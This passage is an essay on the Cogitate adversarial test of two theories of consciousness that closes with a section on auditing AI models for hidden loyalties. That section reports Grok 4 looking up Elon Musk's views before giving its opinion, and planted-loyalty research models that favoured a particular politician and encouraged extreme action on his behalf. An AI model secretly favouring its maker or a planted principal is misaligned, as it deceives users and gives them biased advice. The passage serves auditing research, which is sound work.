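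The group froze the preregistration before data collection began, but deliberately left most details of the analysis open because nobody yet knew which methods would work best on such recordings. Under the 2023 protocol, they would develop the analysis on one half of the data and test it on the other, so that nobody could tune the methods to the final result. They ended up using brain scans from about one third of the participants for development. They wrote the chosen methods into a new version of the preregistration in December 2022, then ran them on the scans from the remaining two thirds.

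The team did not set aside any of the electrode recordings, because few patients have such electrodes and surgeons place them differently in each one. Several of the most important results came from these recordings, and the team had no untouched data on which to check the analysis behind them.

### The task

Participants watched pictures appear one at a time in the centre of a screen. The pictures showed faces, objects, letters or "false fonts", which are meaningless shapes that look like letters. Each category had 20 different examples. Each picture faced forwards, left or right and stayed on the screen for 0.5, 1 or 1.5 seconds.

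At the start of each block, participants learned two targets to look for, such as a particular face and a particular object. The other faces and objects in that block were relevant to the task, because participants had to check them, while letters and false fonts were irrelevant. In other blocks the targets were a letter and a false font, so faces and objects were irrelevant. This let the researchers separate brain activity that goes with seeing a face from activity that goes with searching for one. The direction a picture faced never mattered to the task.

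All the pictures were large and clear. Most experiments on consciousness compare stimuli that people notice with stimuli they miss, but here the researchers wanted to make a theory's failures hard to excuse. If a theory says that a brain area holds the contents of consciousness, and that area shows no trace of a picture the person is plainly looking at, the theory's defenders cannot argue that the picture was too faint. Participants caught about 97% of the targets, according to the supplement by Ferrante and colleagues, and in a surprise memory test in a separate experiment, people remembered the irrelevant pictures about as well as the relevant ones.

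The 256 participants were divided among three methods, each with a different weakness:

| Method | Participants | What it measures | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) | 120 | Changes in blood oxygen across the whole brain | Too slow to follow events within a second |
| Magnetoencephalography (MEG) | 102 | Magnetic fields outside the head, millisecond by millisecond | Uncertain about where in the brain a signal began |
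| Implanted electrodes | 34 | Electrical activity inside the brain | Covers only the places where surgeons put electrodes |

After exclusions, the final test used 73 people for fMRI and 65 for MEG. The team had hoped for 50 patients with electrodes, but the pandemic limited recruitment. They kept three patients whose performance fell slightly below the agreed minimum.

### The three predictions

Each theory had its own criterion for each prediction.

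| Prediction | Theory | Criterion | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Where the brain holds information about a picture | IIT | Category and orientation are both readable from posterior cortex, and adding prefrontal data does not help | Both readable with all three methods; prefrontal data added nothing in the critical tests |
| | GNWT | Category and orientation are both readable from prefrontal cortex | Category readable; orientation not readable with electrodes or fMRI, and barely above chance with MEG |
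| 2. How the brain maintains an experience | IIT | Posterior activity and information last as long as the picture, for at least one feature | 25 of 657 electrodes tracked duration; information about category lasted, information about orientation did not |
| | GNWT | Prefrontal activity rises briefly when the picture appears and again when it disappears | None of 655 electrodes showed this pattern |
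| 3. Which areas work together | IIT | Areas selective for faces or objects stay in synchrony with early visual areas | Only brief synchrony, at lower frequencies than predicted |
| | GNWT | The same selective areas connect briefly with prefrontal cortex, 0.3 to 0.5 seconds after the picture appears | No support on the agreed measure; some on a measure added later |

*Criteria and results from Ferrante and colleagues.*

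#### Reading a picture from the brain

To *decode* a picture, researchers train a program on recordings labelled by category, such as "face" or "object", then test whether it can label new recordings. Here they trained it on trials in which the pictures were relevant to the task and tested it on trials in which they were irrelevant, and vice versa, so a program that had only learned to recognise the effort of searching would fail.

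Using recordings from implanted electrodes, the program distinguished faces from objects more than 95% of the time from posterior activity and about 70% of the time from prefrontal activity, where guessing would give 50%. The prefrontal information lasted only a few tenths of a second. With fMRI data, the program's accuracy was about 75% for posterior areas and 60% for parts of the prefrontal cortex. MEG data also contained this information in both regions, so the results up to this point were consistent with both theories.

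The results for face orientation differed between the two brain regions. Faces pointed in one of three directions, so guessing would be right 33% of the time. Using posterior activity, the program identified the direction about 95% of the time with electrodes, 75% with MEG and 45% with fMRI. Using prefrontal activity, it did no better than guessing with electrodes or fMRI. With MEG it was right 35% of the time, which was statistically above chance, but activity at the back of the head can appear in MEG recordings as activity at the front, and the researchers could not rule that out here.

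Finding nothing is weak evidence if the search was poor, so the team also calculated *Bayes factors*, which compare how probable the data are under two hypotheses. The data from the prefrontal electrodes were five to nine times more probable if there was no information about face orientation than if there was some. In the fMRI data, between a third and a little over half of the small volumes of prefrontal tissue gave substantial evidence of no information, at most 9% gave evidence of some, and the rest were inconclusive.

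IIT passed another test. If the prefrontal cortex contributed something to the content of an experience that posterior areas lacked, adding prefrontal data should have helped the program. With electrodes and MEG, the added data did not help and sometimes made the program worse. The test put only IIT at risk, because GNWT holds that the workspace passes information on without adding to it.

#### Following an experience over time

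The theories predict different brain activity in someone who looks at a face for a second and a half. Under IIT, neurons at the back of the brain should stay active the whole time. Under GNWT, the workspace needs updating only when something changes, so the prefrontal cortex should ignite when the face appears, fall quiet while the information stays in a silent form, and ignite again when a blank screen replaces the face.

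The team found that 25 of 657 posterior electrodes stayed active longer when a picture was shown for longer. Twelve did this for every category of picture and were mostly in early visual areas, while thirteen did it only for particular categories, usually faces. Of the 53 electrodes that responded more to faces than to other categories, most responded only briefly when the picture appeared, and just 8 stayed active. IIT still met its criterion, because the agreed test was whether sustained activity was absent, and the team had found some. An opponent might have wanted a minimum number of electrodes. Two auditors would have the same problem if they agreed to call a model disloyal when favouritism "is present" in its answers, then found it in 31 of 2,000 transcripts.

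Under IIT, information about the picture also had to last, not only activity. The researchers tested this by checking whether patterns of activity stayed similar over time for pictures of the same kind and different for pictures of different kinds. In posterior areas, the difference between faces and objects lasted. So did information about which object, letter or false font a person was seeing, but not about which face. Information about the direction of a face was weak and gone after half a second, although the face was still on the screen, pointing the same way.

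GNWT predicted that prefrontal areas would respond both when a picture appeared and when it disappeared. Of the 655 prefrontal electrodes, 123 responded when the picture appeared, but none responded in the predicted way at both points. The Bayes factors favoured other explanations at every prefrontal electrode. The method could detect the pattern, since it did so at ten electrodes in visual areas. When the researchers searched without the agreed time windows, they found one prefrontal electrode that responded at both points, but earlier than the theory predicted. Information about category also appeared with the picture but did not return when the picture disappeared.

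The MEG results were largely inconclusive. In the preregistered analysis of fast rhythms, neither theory's predicted pattern fitted the data. An analysis of slower rhythms found GNWT's predicted pattern in some places, including one at the front of the brain, but the result depended on the analysis settings and might again have come from activity further back.

In the 2023 protocol, Melloni and colleagues were cautious about predicting the second ignition. In one passage, they expected it when a picture disappears "if this offset is consciously detected", and in another they wrote that it would "possibly" occur. The criterion that Ferrante and colleagues report includes no such condition. Conditions like these should be in the criterion, because otherwise the losing side can reasonably say that its prediction was not quite what the other side tested.

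#### Looking for areas that work together

Brain activity rises and falls in rhythms. When two areas communicate, their rhythms may keep in step. The agreed measure for the third prediction was how consistently they did so from one trial to the next. For IIT's prediction to hold, areas that respond most strongly to faces or objects had to stay in step with early visual areas, the first parts of the cortex to process signals from the eyes. For GNWT's prediction to hold, they had to connect briefly with the prefrontal cortex.

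Neither prediction held. Early visual areas synchronized with the selective areas, but for less than three quarters of a second and only in slow rhythms, whereas IIT predicted fast ones. Most of this synchrony came from both areas reacting to the same picture. Electrode recordings showed no sign of the link to the prefrontal cortex in the period GNWT specified.

The team then tried a different measure, based on whether the strength of activity in two areas rose and fell together, because the agreed measure had found nothing and, they said, is easily upset by noise. On the new measure, the electrodes showed a link between the selective areas and the prefrontal cortex at the time GNWT predicted. The link with early visual areas was again briefer than IIT predicted. An fMRI analysis found that an area selective for faces was connected with both early visual and prefrontal areas, as both theories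 would expect, but it found nothing comparable for objects. fMRI is also too slow to show whether a connection lasts.

The team had a sensible reason for trying a second measure and labelled the work exploratory. The result still deserves less weight than that of the agreed test, because the researchers chose the second measure knowing that the agreed test had come out badly for both sides, and they might have tried a third if the second had also found nothing.

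The evidence against IIT on this prediction is also weaker than it looks. Only 12 electrodes were in early visual areas, compared with 472 in the prefrontal cortex. The Bayes factors in favour of no sustained synchrony ranged from 1.15 to 4.9, and at 1.15 the data barely favour either possibility. The team had also preregistered that it would analyse only electrodes with sustained activity, but there were too few of these, so it relaxed the rule. IIT's proponents criticised this change in their reply. Ferrante and colleagues report similar results when they restricted the analysis to active electrodes.

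### When one success is enough

Ferrante and colleagues describe their approach as lenient because a theory avoided failure if there was evidence for any one of its tested features. Suppose a theory is false, but each of three features has a 5% chance of appearing to support it by luck. If the three are independent, the theory will pass about 14% of the time when one success is enough, and about once in 8,000 times when it needs all three. If the theory is instead true and each feature has an 80% chance of showing up in the data, it will pass more than 99% of the time under the lenient rule but only about half the time under the strict one. The lenient rule therefore protects a true theory from bad luck, but it also makes a pass weaker evidence for a theory and a failure stronger evidence against it.

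Under the lenient rule for the second prediction, a theory passed if the expected pattern appeared for category, identity or orientation. IIT passed on category, with some support from identity, despite failing on orientation. GNWT could have passed the same way, but the prefrontal cortex did not show the pattern for any feature. Leniency did not affect the agreed test of the third prediction, because neither faces nor objects produced the required synchrony.

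The first prediction is harder to score. The preregistered criterion required success on both category and orientation, but it was lenient within each. A theory could pass if decoding distinguished either faces from objects or letters from false fonts, and identified the orientation of just one category. Ferrante and colleagues emphasise the requirement for both when they present the results, and call it a stringent test. Yet when they explain the lenient approach in their discussion, they give decoding of "category or orientation" as an example of sufficient evidence.

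If category alone was enough, GNWT passed comfortably. If both were needed, it failed with electrodes and fMRI, and the only result in its favour is an MEG score of 35%, where guessing gives 33%. The written criterion should take priority over a later description of it, and on that reading GNWT either failed the first prediction or passed on one doubtful result. Ferrante and colleagues call the limited information about orientation and identity a key challenge to the theory. Auditors could easily have the same problem if one part of their agreement required a model to favour its principal in both hiring and purchasing decisions and another part treated either as sufficient, because each auditor would quote the part that suited them.

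### Why there was no verdict

The neutral consortium gave more weight to failed predictions than to successful ones, following a view in the philosophy of science that failures are more informative. It considered the lack of sustained synchrony at the back of the brain the most direct challenge to IIT because, according to the theory, the state of the network, including its connections, determines what a person experiences. It also counted the lack of evidence for lasting information about orientation as a challenge to IIT, since orientation was part of what participants consciously saw. It remained unclear whether and how the brain maintains that information.

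The consortium thought the most serious problem for GNWT was the lack of ignition when a picture disappeared. When a blank screen replaces a face, a person's experience clearly changes, and the workspace should have registered that change somehow. The consortium also asked whether the prefrontal cortex broadcasts everything a person is conscious of, as the theory holds, or only some of it, such as general categories.

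The evidence against GNWT's second ignition is stronger than the evidence against synchrony. The same prefrontal electrodes that detected no ignition when a picture disappeared picked up a clear response when it appeared, and the analysis found the expected pattern elsewhere in the brain. The synchrony result has no comparable checks and depended heavily on a dozen electrodes.

These results do not make IIT the winner, because its successes also support other theories. Ferrante and colleagues note that many theories share its prediction about information at the back of the brain, and that some may share its prediction about duration. IIT's more distinctive prediction, about synchrony, failed. GNWT's failures count against some rival accounts too, because they also expect the prefrontal cortex to supply the content of visual experience.

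The 2023 protocol expressed hope for decisive evidence but acknowledged that the results might be ambiguous. The theorists had agreed what would count as success on each prediction and which predictions mattered most. But they had no formula for combining the results from three predictions, three recording methods and several features into one, and Ferrante and colleagues now say the field urgently needs one. Readers can therefore conclude that GNWT did worse if they care most about the timing of prefrontal activity, or that IIT did worse if they care most about what is unique to each theory.

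The consortium declined to choose between the rival theories. It wrote that readers might expect a definitive verdict, but invited them to weigh the evidence themselves. It published the theorists' replies alongside its own assessment. Neither side gave up its theory.

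## Why did the agreed criteria not end the dispute over consciousness?

Each camp conceded a failure but argued that it mattered little. Melanie Boly, Christof Koch and Giulio Tononi, writing for IIT, accepted that the results did not support their prediction about synchrony. Stanislas Dehaene, writing for GNWT, accepted that some results challenged his theory. In these replies, published with Ferrante and colleagues' paper, the two camps disagreed about almost everything else, including how long participants had been conscious of the pictures they were shown.

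### The reply from integrated information theory

Boly, Koch and Tononi counted two of their three predictions as supported. Activity at the back of the brain was the most reliable guide to what people saw, and some of it lasted as long as the picture was shown. The three theorists took this to corroborate their claim that posterior areas are sufficient for consciousness, and that neither the prefrontal cortex nor global broadcasting is necessary. The data cannot support so strong a claim, because Cogitate recorded brain activity without interfering with it. It could show where information was present, but not which areas are necessary for consciousness.

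Proponents of integrated information theory blamed the missing synchrony mainly on the electrodes in early visual areas, saying a dozen was too few. This is their best argument. The test was not severe by Mayo's standard, because it might well have found nothing even if the synchrony was there.

They also suggested that they had named the wrong frequency, and proposed the slower rhythms in which some synchrony had appeared instead of the fast gamma range. But that synchrony was brief, so changing the frequency would still not support the claim that synchrony lasts as long as the experience.

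Their third complaint was about the choice of electrodes. The preregistration required electrodes to be active in all three time windows, the last ending 1.5 seconds after the picture appeared, but the team accepted electrodes that were active in any one of them. The theorists argued that this let in many sites that probably had nothing to do with consciousness, and that it may have made the synchrony look brief. Ferrante and colleagues' check on "activated" electrodes answers this only if those electrodes stayed active throughout. The complaint is also in tension with the one about coverage, because the stricter rule would have left even fewer electrodes to analyse.

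Finally, the theorists offered an explanation for why information about a face's direction faded after half a second. Tiny eye movements seemed to become more frequent at about that point. Each one shifts the image slightly, so different neurons in early visual areas respond, even though the person still sees the face pointing the same way. Researchers could check this by comparing trials with many of these movements to trials with few.

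### The reply from workspace theory

Dehaene thought the positive results, which IIT's proponents had not predicted, mattered more than the missing ones. The prefrontal cortex had responded briefly to the pictures, and differently to different kinds of picture, even when they were irrelevant to the task. Its connections with areas selective for faces and objects had also strengthened briefly, although that finding came from the measure the team added later.

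Dehaene then questioned whether participants had stayed conscious of each picture until it disappeared. They sat through 576 to 1,440 trials, depending on the method, and he thought they probably noticed each picture and then let their minds move on, which would explain why prefrontal activity was brief. They may never have been aware of which way the picture faced, or paid attention to its disappearance, which gave them no useful information. He proposed making the disappearance more noticeable, for instance by having an object pass behind a screen, and asking people how long they had kept the image in mind.

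If he is right, IIT loses one of its successes too, because posterior activity that lasts as long as the picture would then outlast the experience. Dehaene added that visual neurons respond selectively to pictures during inattention and even under general anaesthesia, so any physiologist would have expected the lasting activity. GNWT treats it as unconscious processing. He also thought the theories had taken unequal risks, since the experiment did not test IIT's mathematics, including phi.

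Dehaene blamed the instruments for the apparent lack of information in the prefrontal cortex about which way a face pointed. He argued that prefrontal neurons with different preferences lie intermixed, while a large electrode pools the activity of tens of thousands of neurons. Dehaene (2026) still argued for detailed prefrontal codes in a February lecture at the Collège de France. He cited a study of ambiguous moving images in which individual prefrontal neurons switched on and off as perception changed. Eye movements revealed each change, so nobody had to report it. Such recordings make it plausible that Cogitate's electrodes missed fine detail. They do less to explain the missing response when a picture disappeared, because the electrodes readily detected a response when it appeared.

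### How a theory survives a failed prediction

Dehaene's reply illustrates the *Duhem–Quine problem*, named after the physicist Pierre Duhem and the philosopher W. V. Quine. A theory rarely implies a result by itself. To predict a prefrontal response when a picture disappears, a workspace theorist has to assume all of the following:

- Consciousness is the broadcasting of information through a workspace.
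- The workspace ignites whenever the conscious content changes.
- The ignition reaches the prefrontal cortex.
- Participants consciously notice that the picture has gone.
- The electrodes can detect the ignition.

If the response is missing, at least one of these statements is false. Logic alone can't identify which one, but evidence can narrow the choice. The results at picture onset support the last statement. Nobody measured the fourth, because the surprise memory test showed only that people had seen the pictures, not that they had noticed the moment each one vanished. Dehaene blamed the assumption with the least evidence behind it, which was reasonable but also convenient for his theory.

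The philosopher Imre Lakatos thought scientists usually behave this way. He divided a theory into a core, which its supporters will not give up, and a protective belt of auxiliary assumptions, which they revise when a prediction fails. A revision is *progressive* if it leads to new predictions and some of them come true. If revisions only explain away the last failure, the research programme is *degenerating*, though Lakatos thought only a better programme could replace it. *(Dis)confirming theories of consciousness and their predictions* (Negro, 2024) applied this account to Cogitate and concluded that, on Lakatos's view, Dehaene was rational to defend his theory and wait for the second experiment.

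The same distinction applies to an auditor who suspects that a model is loyal to a chief executive. If the model passes a test, the auditor may say that the test did not include the condition that activates the loyalty. This response is progressive if the auditor names another condition and then finds that the model favours the executive under it. If the auditor names a new condition after every clean result, no test can count against the accusation.

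Negro contrasts Cogitate with the 1919 measurements of starlight passing close to the sun. Einstein's theory predicted a deflection of 1.75 arc seconds, and Newton's predicted 0.87. Two expeditions measured 1.98 and 1.61, with margins of error small enough to rule out Newton's figure. Because the two theories predicted different values for the same quantity, a result that supported Einstein's theory had to count against Newton's. Cogitate mostly tested each theory separately and in a different part of the brain, so both could pass or both could fail.

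Negro would weigh a result by whether the theorists predicted it or explained it afterwards, how closely it bears on the theory's core, and how bold the prediction was. By those standards, a finding of lasting synchrony would have supported IIT far more than the finding of information at the back of the brain did.

### What firmer wording could have prevented

The consortium treated the lack of ignition when a picture disappeared as GNWT's most serious problem. Documents differ on how firmly the workspace theorists had committed themselves to predicting that ignition. The latest, *Protocol for testing global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Gibbons, McBride and colleagues, 2026), is a plan for a follow-up study in animals. Its co-authors include Tononi, Koch and the workspace theorist Lionel Naccache, but not Dehaene.

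| Document | Ignition when the picture disappears |
|---|---|
| 2023 protocol, on the theory | Expected, if the person consciously detects the disappearance |
| 2023 protocol, on the analysis | "Possibly" |
| 2025 results, on the criterion | Required, with no condition attached |
| 2025 results, Dehaene's reply | Its absence is "challenging", but participants may not have attended |
| 2026 animal protocol | Not a direct prediction; a weak commitment |

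The 2026 position isn't simply a retreat, since the condition about noticing was already there in 2023. But Melloni and colleagues also stated in the 2023 protocol that they assumed participants "will experience the stimuli for as long as they are on-screen". They reasoned that the pictures were clear, nothing competed with them, and eye trackers would confirm that people were looking. As a co-author, Dehaene had agreed to both this assumption and the exception he later used to avoid it.

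Firmer wording could have prevented this reply. The two sides could have agreed to ask participants, on some trials, whether they had noticed the picture disappear. Or Dehaene could have accepted in writing that, for this experiment, looking at the screen would count as noticing. If he had refused, everyone would have known before data collection began that the test could not settle much.

The agreement could also have dealt with the shortage of electrodes. Surgeons place them for medical reasons, so the researchers could foresee that some areas would have few. They could have agreed on how many electrodes in early visual areas the synchrony test needed to count, and on what to do if too few stayed active. The agreement was already precise about the frequency range, because IIT's proponents had named gamma. That did not stop them from proposing another range afterwards, but it made the change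 easy to see.

Other replies objected that the electrodes did not record single neurons and that the study recorded brain activity without intervening in it. No wording of the criteria could have removed these limits. Ferrante and colleagues point out that the leading theorists had accepted the combination of three methods as the most powerful approach, but the best available approach can still be too coarse. Negro expected adversarial collaboration to prevent theorists from dismissing evidence because of its methods, but both camps still did so, at least in part.

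A more worrying change in the 2026 protocol has attracted less attention. In 2023, workspace theorists held that the workspace can become inactive during a lasting experience. In the 2026 version of the theory, the workspace actively maintains the information for as long as the person is conscious of it. Combined with Dehaene's reply, this makes it easy to explain the brief prefrontal activity Cogitate recorded as a sign that people were only briefly conscious of the pictures. That may be true, but researchers need some other way to tell how long the experience lasted. If they infer it from prefrontal activity, no recording could contradict the theory.

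### The charge of pseudoscience

A much angrier dispute also centred on the gap between a theory's core and its testable predictions. Cogitate presented its first results in New York in June 2023. At the same event, Koch conceded a 25-year-old bet with the philosopher David Chalmers about finding the basis of consciousness in the brain (the subject of Nautilus' *Inside the Big Bet on Consciousness*). Some press coverage treated IIT as a leading, well-tested theory. That September, 124 researchers, including supporters of rival theories, signed an open letter saying that IIT should be labelled "pseudoscience" until the theory as a whole could be tested. They objected that Cogitate had tested claims about the brain that do not follow from the theory's central ideas.

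The argument moved in 2025 to *Nature Neuroscience*, where the critics maintained in *What makes a theory of consciousness unscientific?* that experiments could not test IIT's core claims. Tononi and colleagues replied in *Consciousness or pseudo-consciousness?* that their critics assumed consciousness is a kind of computation, whereas IIT starts from experience itself.

One argument about testability concerns a network with feedback loops and a second network that "unfolds" it into a chain where signals travel only forwards. The two can behave identically, even when asked whether they are conscious, yet IIT assigns them different values of phi. No experiment based on behaviour could therefore show that IIT is right about the difference. *Beyond Cortical Signatures* (Svet and Perera Molligoda Arachchige, 2026) reports that some defenders of IIT reply that behaviour is not the only admissible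 evidence. The two reviewers think the difficulty goes beyond IIT, because any test of a theory of consciousness needs some independent sign of who or what is conscious.

The letter was right that Cogitate left IIT's core largely untested, but the same was true of GNWT's. IIT's proponents had at least agreed in advance to a specific prediction about synchrony, which failed. Calling IIT "pseudoscience" adds nothing to that result, and the list of predictions is a better guide to how the theory is doing.

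### Scores instead of passes and failures

Andrew Corcoran, Jakob Hohwy and Karl Friston proposed a different way to judge such contests in *Accelerating scientific progress through Bayesian adversarial collaboration* (2023). They thought adversarial collaboration had focused too much on falsifying theories. In their scheme, each side turns its theory into a statistical model that assigns a probability to every possible result. After the experiment, researchers compare the models using Bayes factors, a method called *Bayesian model comparison*. Evidence accumulates across studies, so several experiments can together favour one theory even if none is decisive.

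Here is how this would handle the missing ignition, using invented numbers. Suppose that if GNWT is true, researchers have a 90% chance of detecting ignition when participants notice that a picture has disappeared, and a 5% chance when they don't. If a rival theory is true, the chance is 5% in either case. A GNWT theorist must then say, before the experiment, how likely participants are to notice.

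| Stated chance that participants notice | Bayes factor against GNWT if there is no ignition | Bayes factor for GNWT if there is ignition |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 6.7 | 17 |
| 50% | 1.8 | 9.5 |

A theorist who is confident that people will notice stands to lose more and gain more than one who writes "possibly". The hesitant theorist loses almost nothing from a failure but gains only about half as much from a success. The calculation also divides the blame for a failure between the theory and the assumption that people noticed. If GNWT is true and no ignition appears, the confident theorist's estimate that people noticed should fall from 95% to 67%, and the hesitant theorist's from 50% to about 10%. Either of them can still say that participants weren't paying attention, but the calculation has already fixed how much the failure counts against the theory.

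This kind of scoring is difficult because neither theory supplies a probability that someone will notice a blank screen. The two sides would have to negotiate one, and the loser could still say that the statistical model represented the theory poorly. Negro regards such scoring as a complement to philosophical judgement, which seems right. It might help most before the experiment. If Dehaene had insisted on a probability of 50%, everyone could have seen that a missing response would barely count against his theory, and they could have designed a better test.

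### The next tests

In his reply, Dehaene looked ahead to Cogitate's second experiment, which uses a video game. Players catch falling discs of one colour while background pictures appear for half a second each. The game sometimes pauses, an arrow points to where a picture has just been, and the player says whether they saw anything there. GNWT's proponents expect stronger prefrontal activity for noticed pictures, starting about a quarter of a second after they appear. They also expect more prefrontal activity *before* a picture that the player misses, because the workspace is busy with something else. IIT's proponents expect the state of posterior areas to determine what the player notices.

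None of the four sets of predictions in this experiment's protocol concerns what happens when a picture disappears, so the results will not settle that argument. The consortium said in 2025 that it would report the results in a later paper. Svet and Perera Molligoda Arachchige relied only on the first experiment when they assessed Cogitate in October 2026.

Gibbons and colleagues plan to test both theories in macaques and mice, using probes that record individual neurons. They will also disrupt the prefrontal cortex, using electrical stimulation in the monkeys and light that silences neurons in the mice, to see whether information about a picture or sound survives elsewhere in the brain. Disrupting the cortex answers Dehaene's complaint that recordings cannot show causation. The monkeys will see some pictures for only a fiftieth of a second, and a scrambled image will follow some of these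 to hide them. The researchers can then compare brain activity with and without awareness, which Cogitate's first experiment could not do.

Their criteria are more exact than Cogitate's. A Bayes factor above 10 counts as strong evidence for an effect and one below 1/10 as strong evidence against it, and a table lists which combination of results each theory needs to pass. But the table has problems of its own:

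- Both theories can pass the test of interference. GNWT passes if disturbing the prefrontal cortex changes how well researchers can read a stimulus from the parietal cortex in monkeys, and makes it harder to read in mice. IIT passes if the stimulus is still readable from parietal or sensory areas at all. If it becomes harder to read but not impossible, each side can claim success.
- The monkey recordings do not cover the early visual areas whose thin coverage IIT's proponents blamed in 2025. The mouse recordings do include primary visual cortex.
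- GNWT now has the workspace maintain information throughout an experience, but its pass rule for timing covers only the period around the start of the stimulus.
- The stated plan is to collect data until the Bayes factor reaches 10 in favour of an effect. The table gives no matching point at which to stop if the evidence goes the other way. Without an effect, the chance of ever reaching 10 is at most one in ten, so a researcher who followed the rule literally would usually never finish.

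Svet and Perera Molligoda Arachchige doubt that more tests of this general kind will separate the theories. They examined what 12 accounts of consciousness predict about ten things researchers might measure. Most of the predictions concerned activity in the cortex, and rival theories often made the same ones. Measuring something new will not help if the theories make no predictions about it. The two authors found only one measurement outside the usual range on which theories might make opposing predictions: whether consciousness plays any part in conflicts confined to involuntary bodily functions. Researchers cannot yet run that test properly, because they have no validated way to detect awareness of such internal signals without asking the subject. The pair disclose that three of the ten measurements overlap with a theory of their own, so their choice of measurements calls for some caution.

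### Faults in the written criteria

Much of the argument after Cogitate was about gaps in the agreement that someone could have filled beforehand.

| Fault | What happened | What the agreement could have said |
|---|---|---|
| A condition missing from the criterion | The protocol expected ignition only if people noticed the disappearance; the criterion required it regardless | Every condition, next to the prediction it limits |
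| An assumption nobody measured | The sides assumed that people were conscious of a picture for as long as it was on the screen | How to check the assumption, or that neither side may appeal to its failure |
| No minimum for a fair test | Twelve electrodes had to represent early visual areas | The smallest sample that counts, and that anything less leaves the question open |
| No fallback | Too few electrodes met the selection rule, so the team relaxed it | What to do if the data cannot satisfy the rule |
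| "And" in one place, "or" in another | Readers can score GNWT's first prediction either way | One formula, which overrides every other description |
| Separate tests for each side | Both theories could pass, or both could fail | At least one result that counts for one side and against the other |

The dispute also continued because the two sides had agreed on what would count against each prediction, but not on which claims its supporters would give up if it failed. Dehaene could have agreed to give up something smaller than his whole theory, such as the claim that the prefrontal cortex registers every change in what a person is conscious of. An auditor could likewise agree to stop saying that a model favours the chief executive's companies in purchasing decisions if it passes the test, while remaining free to suspect it in other areas.

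## What can count as evidence that a model has a hidden loyalty?

Anyone who accuses a model of a hidden loyalty is claiming that the model favours a particular principal, that nobody has disclosed this, and that somebody put the loyalty there on purpose. Each claim needs different evidence. For example, transcripts may show that a model steers contracts to the chief executive's company, but they cannot show whether anyone disclosed this or who intended it.

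The claims also matter differently to a buyer. A buyer can accept or refuse an open loyalty. An unintended bias can do as much harm as a deliberate one and may be reason enough not to buy the model, but it does not show that the company betrayed anyone.

### Grok 4 and Elon Musk

It is easy to show that Grok 4 deferred to Elon Musk in July 2025, but hard to explain why. In *Grok*, the software developer Simon Willison (2025) describes asking the model for a one-word answer on whom it supported in the conflict between Israel and the Palestinians. His question did not mention Musk, but the model's visible reasoning showed it looking up Musk's stance and then searching X, Musk's social network, for his posts about the conflict. It answered "Israel". Engadget's *Grok 4 reportedly checks Elon Musk's views before offering its opinion* says that TechCrunch journalists saw similar searches when they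 asked about immigration and abortion.

The behaviour was real but inconsistent. When another user asked about the same conflict, the model searched for Grok's own past statements instead of Musk's and answered "Palestine". When Willison changed "who do you support" to "who should one support", he got a long comparison of both sides' arguments. The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views* (2025) adds that the model did not look up Musk's views when asked about the best type of mango. These cases suggest that Grok 4 sometimes searched for Musk's views when people asked for its own opinion on a controversial subject.

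Secrecy is harder to judge. xAI had not told users about the searches, and the model's instructions, which it repeated to Willison when he asked, did not mention Musk. But anyone who opened the model's reasoning could see what it was doing. Engadget quoted one case in which the reasoning included the words "alignment with Elon Musk's view is considered". Two auditors would have to decide beforehand whether a company has disclosed something that appears in its model's output but not in its documents.

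Later Grok models have openly favoured Musk. For The Decoder's *Interactive demo shows AI models have opinions*, a journalist asked various models to pick their favourite person from four technology executives and Mahatma Gandhi. Nearly every model picked Gandhi in all ten runs, while Grok 4.1 Fast always picked Musk, with the explanation that he led the company that built it.

Willison guessed that Grok 4 was reasoning from information that xAI built it and that Musk owned xAI, and he thought there was a good chance that the behaviour was unintended. xAI gave a similar explanation on 15 July, saying that the model reasoned that an AI has no opinions and then searched for what xAI or Musk had said, to align itself with the company. According to a developer's note in Grok's instructions, this was not "the desired policy for a truth-seeking AI" and a fix to the model itself was on the way.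 Accounts in which xAI calls the behaviour unintended go slightly further than these statements, since a company can disown a policy without explaining how it arose.

xAI's explanation is still more plausible than a plot. Somebody who wanted a secretly loyal model would hardly have let it display its searches. But outsiders had little beyond the company's word. The Decoder noted that xAI had not published a system card, a document that describes a model's training data and evaluations, and even a system card might not have shown who had asked for what.

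### Behaviour under matched controls

A *matched control* is a test case identical to another except for the one thing under study, such as the name of the person who would benefit. In the dispute over the 31 recommendations, the auditors could rerun the same requests with the contractor's and a rival's names swapped on their bids. The result would support the company's auditor if the model still recommended the same bid, and the government's auditor if it recommended whichever bid had the contractor's name on it.

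Lamerton and Roger used controls of this kind on models with a *planted loyalty*, one that researchers put there on purpose so that they can test auditing methods against a known answer. They defined three measures:

- The *activation rate* is the share of conversations showing loyal behaviour when the activation condition is present and the principal is the right one.
- *Activation selectivity* is 100% minus the share showing loyal behaviour when the principal is right but the activation condition is absent.
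- *Principal selectivity* is 100% minus the share showing loyal behaviour when the activation condition is present but somebody else has taken the principal's place.

Suppose the government's auditor suspects that a model favours the chief executive's contractor whenever a public agency is buying. The auditors write requests in which the contractor's bid is clearly not the best, so that recommending it counts as favouritism. In 200 requests the buyer is a public agency, and in another 200 it is a private firm. In a further 100, the buyer is a public agency but a comparable rival has submitted the contractor's bid. Four invented models might score as follows:

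| Model | Favours contractor, public buyer | Favours contractor, private buyer | Favours rival, public buyer | Activation rate | Activation selectivity | Principal selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 140 of 200 | 4 of 200 | 1 of 100 | 70% | 98% | 99% |
| B | 140 of 200 | 4 of 200 | 65 of 100 | 70% | 98% | 35% |
| C | 140 of 200 | 130 of 200 | 1 of 100 | 70% | 35% | 99% |
| D | 2 of 200 | 2 of 200 | 1 of 100 | 1% | 99% | 99% |

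Model A behaves as the government's auditor feared. Model B gives public agencies bad advice, but that advice favours the rival almost as often as the contractor, so the model has a fault but probably no loyalty to the contractor. Model C favours the contractor whoever is buying. Its low activation selectivity does not rule out a loyalty, because a loyalty with wide activation would produce the same score. Model D scores 99% on both kinds of selectivity because it hardly favours anyone. High selectivity is therefore informative only when the activation rate is also high.

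Lamerton and Roger's three main models resembled Model A. Their activation rates were about 70%, and their principal selectivity was 99% or 100%, meaning they almost never encouraged extreme action on behalf of another politician.

The result depends on which other names the auditors try. One variant of the middle-sized model had a principal selectivity of only 81%, and its errors were mostly about politicians who resembled the principal. It showed the behaviour in 9 of 17 conversations about one alternative politician and in none of 11 about another. An auditor who had tried only the second would have concluded that the model favoured only the principal, when it had apparently learned to favour similar politicians too. The same variant also encouraged extreme action in 39 of 100 conversations in which the user wanted to act against the principal. This is odd for a loyal model, and suggests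 that auditors should also test conversations in which the principal stands to lose.

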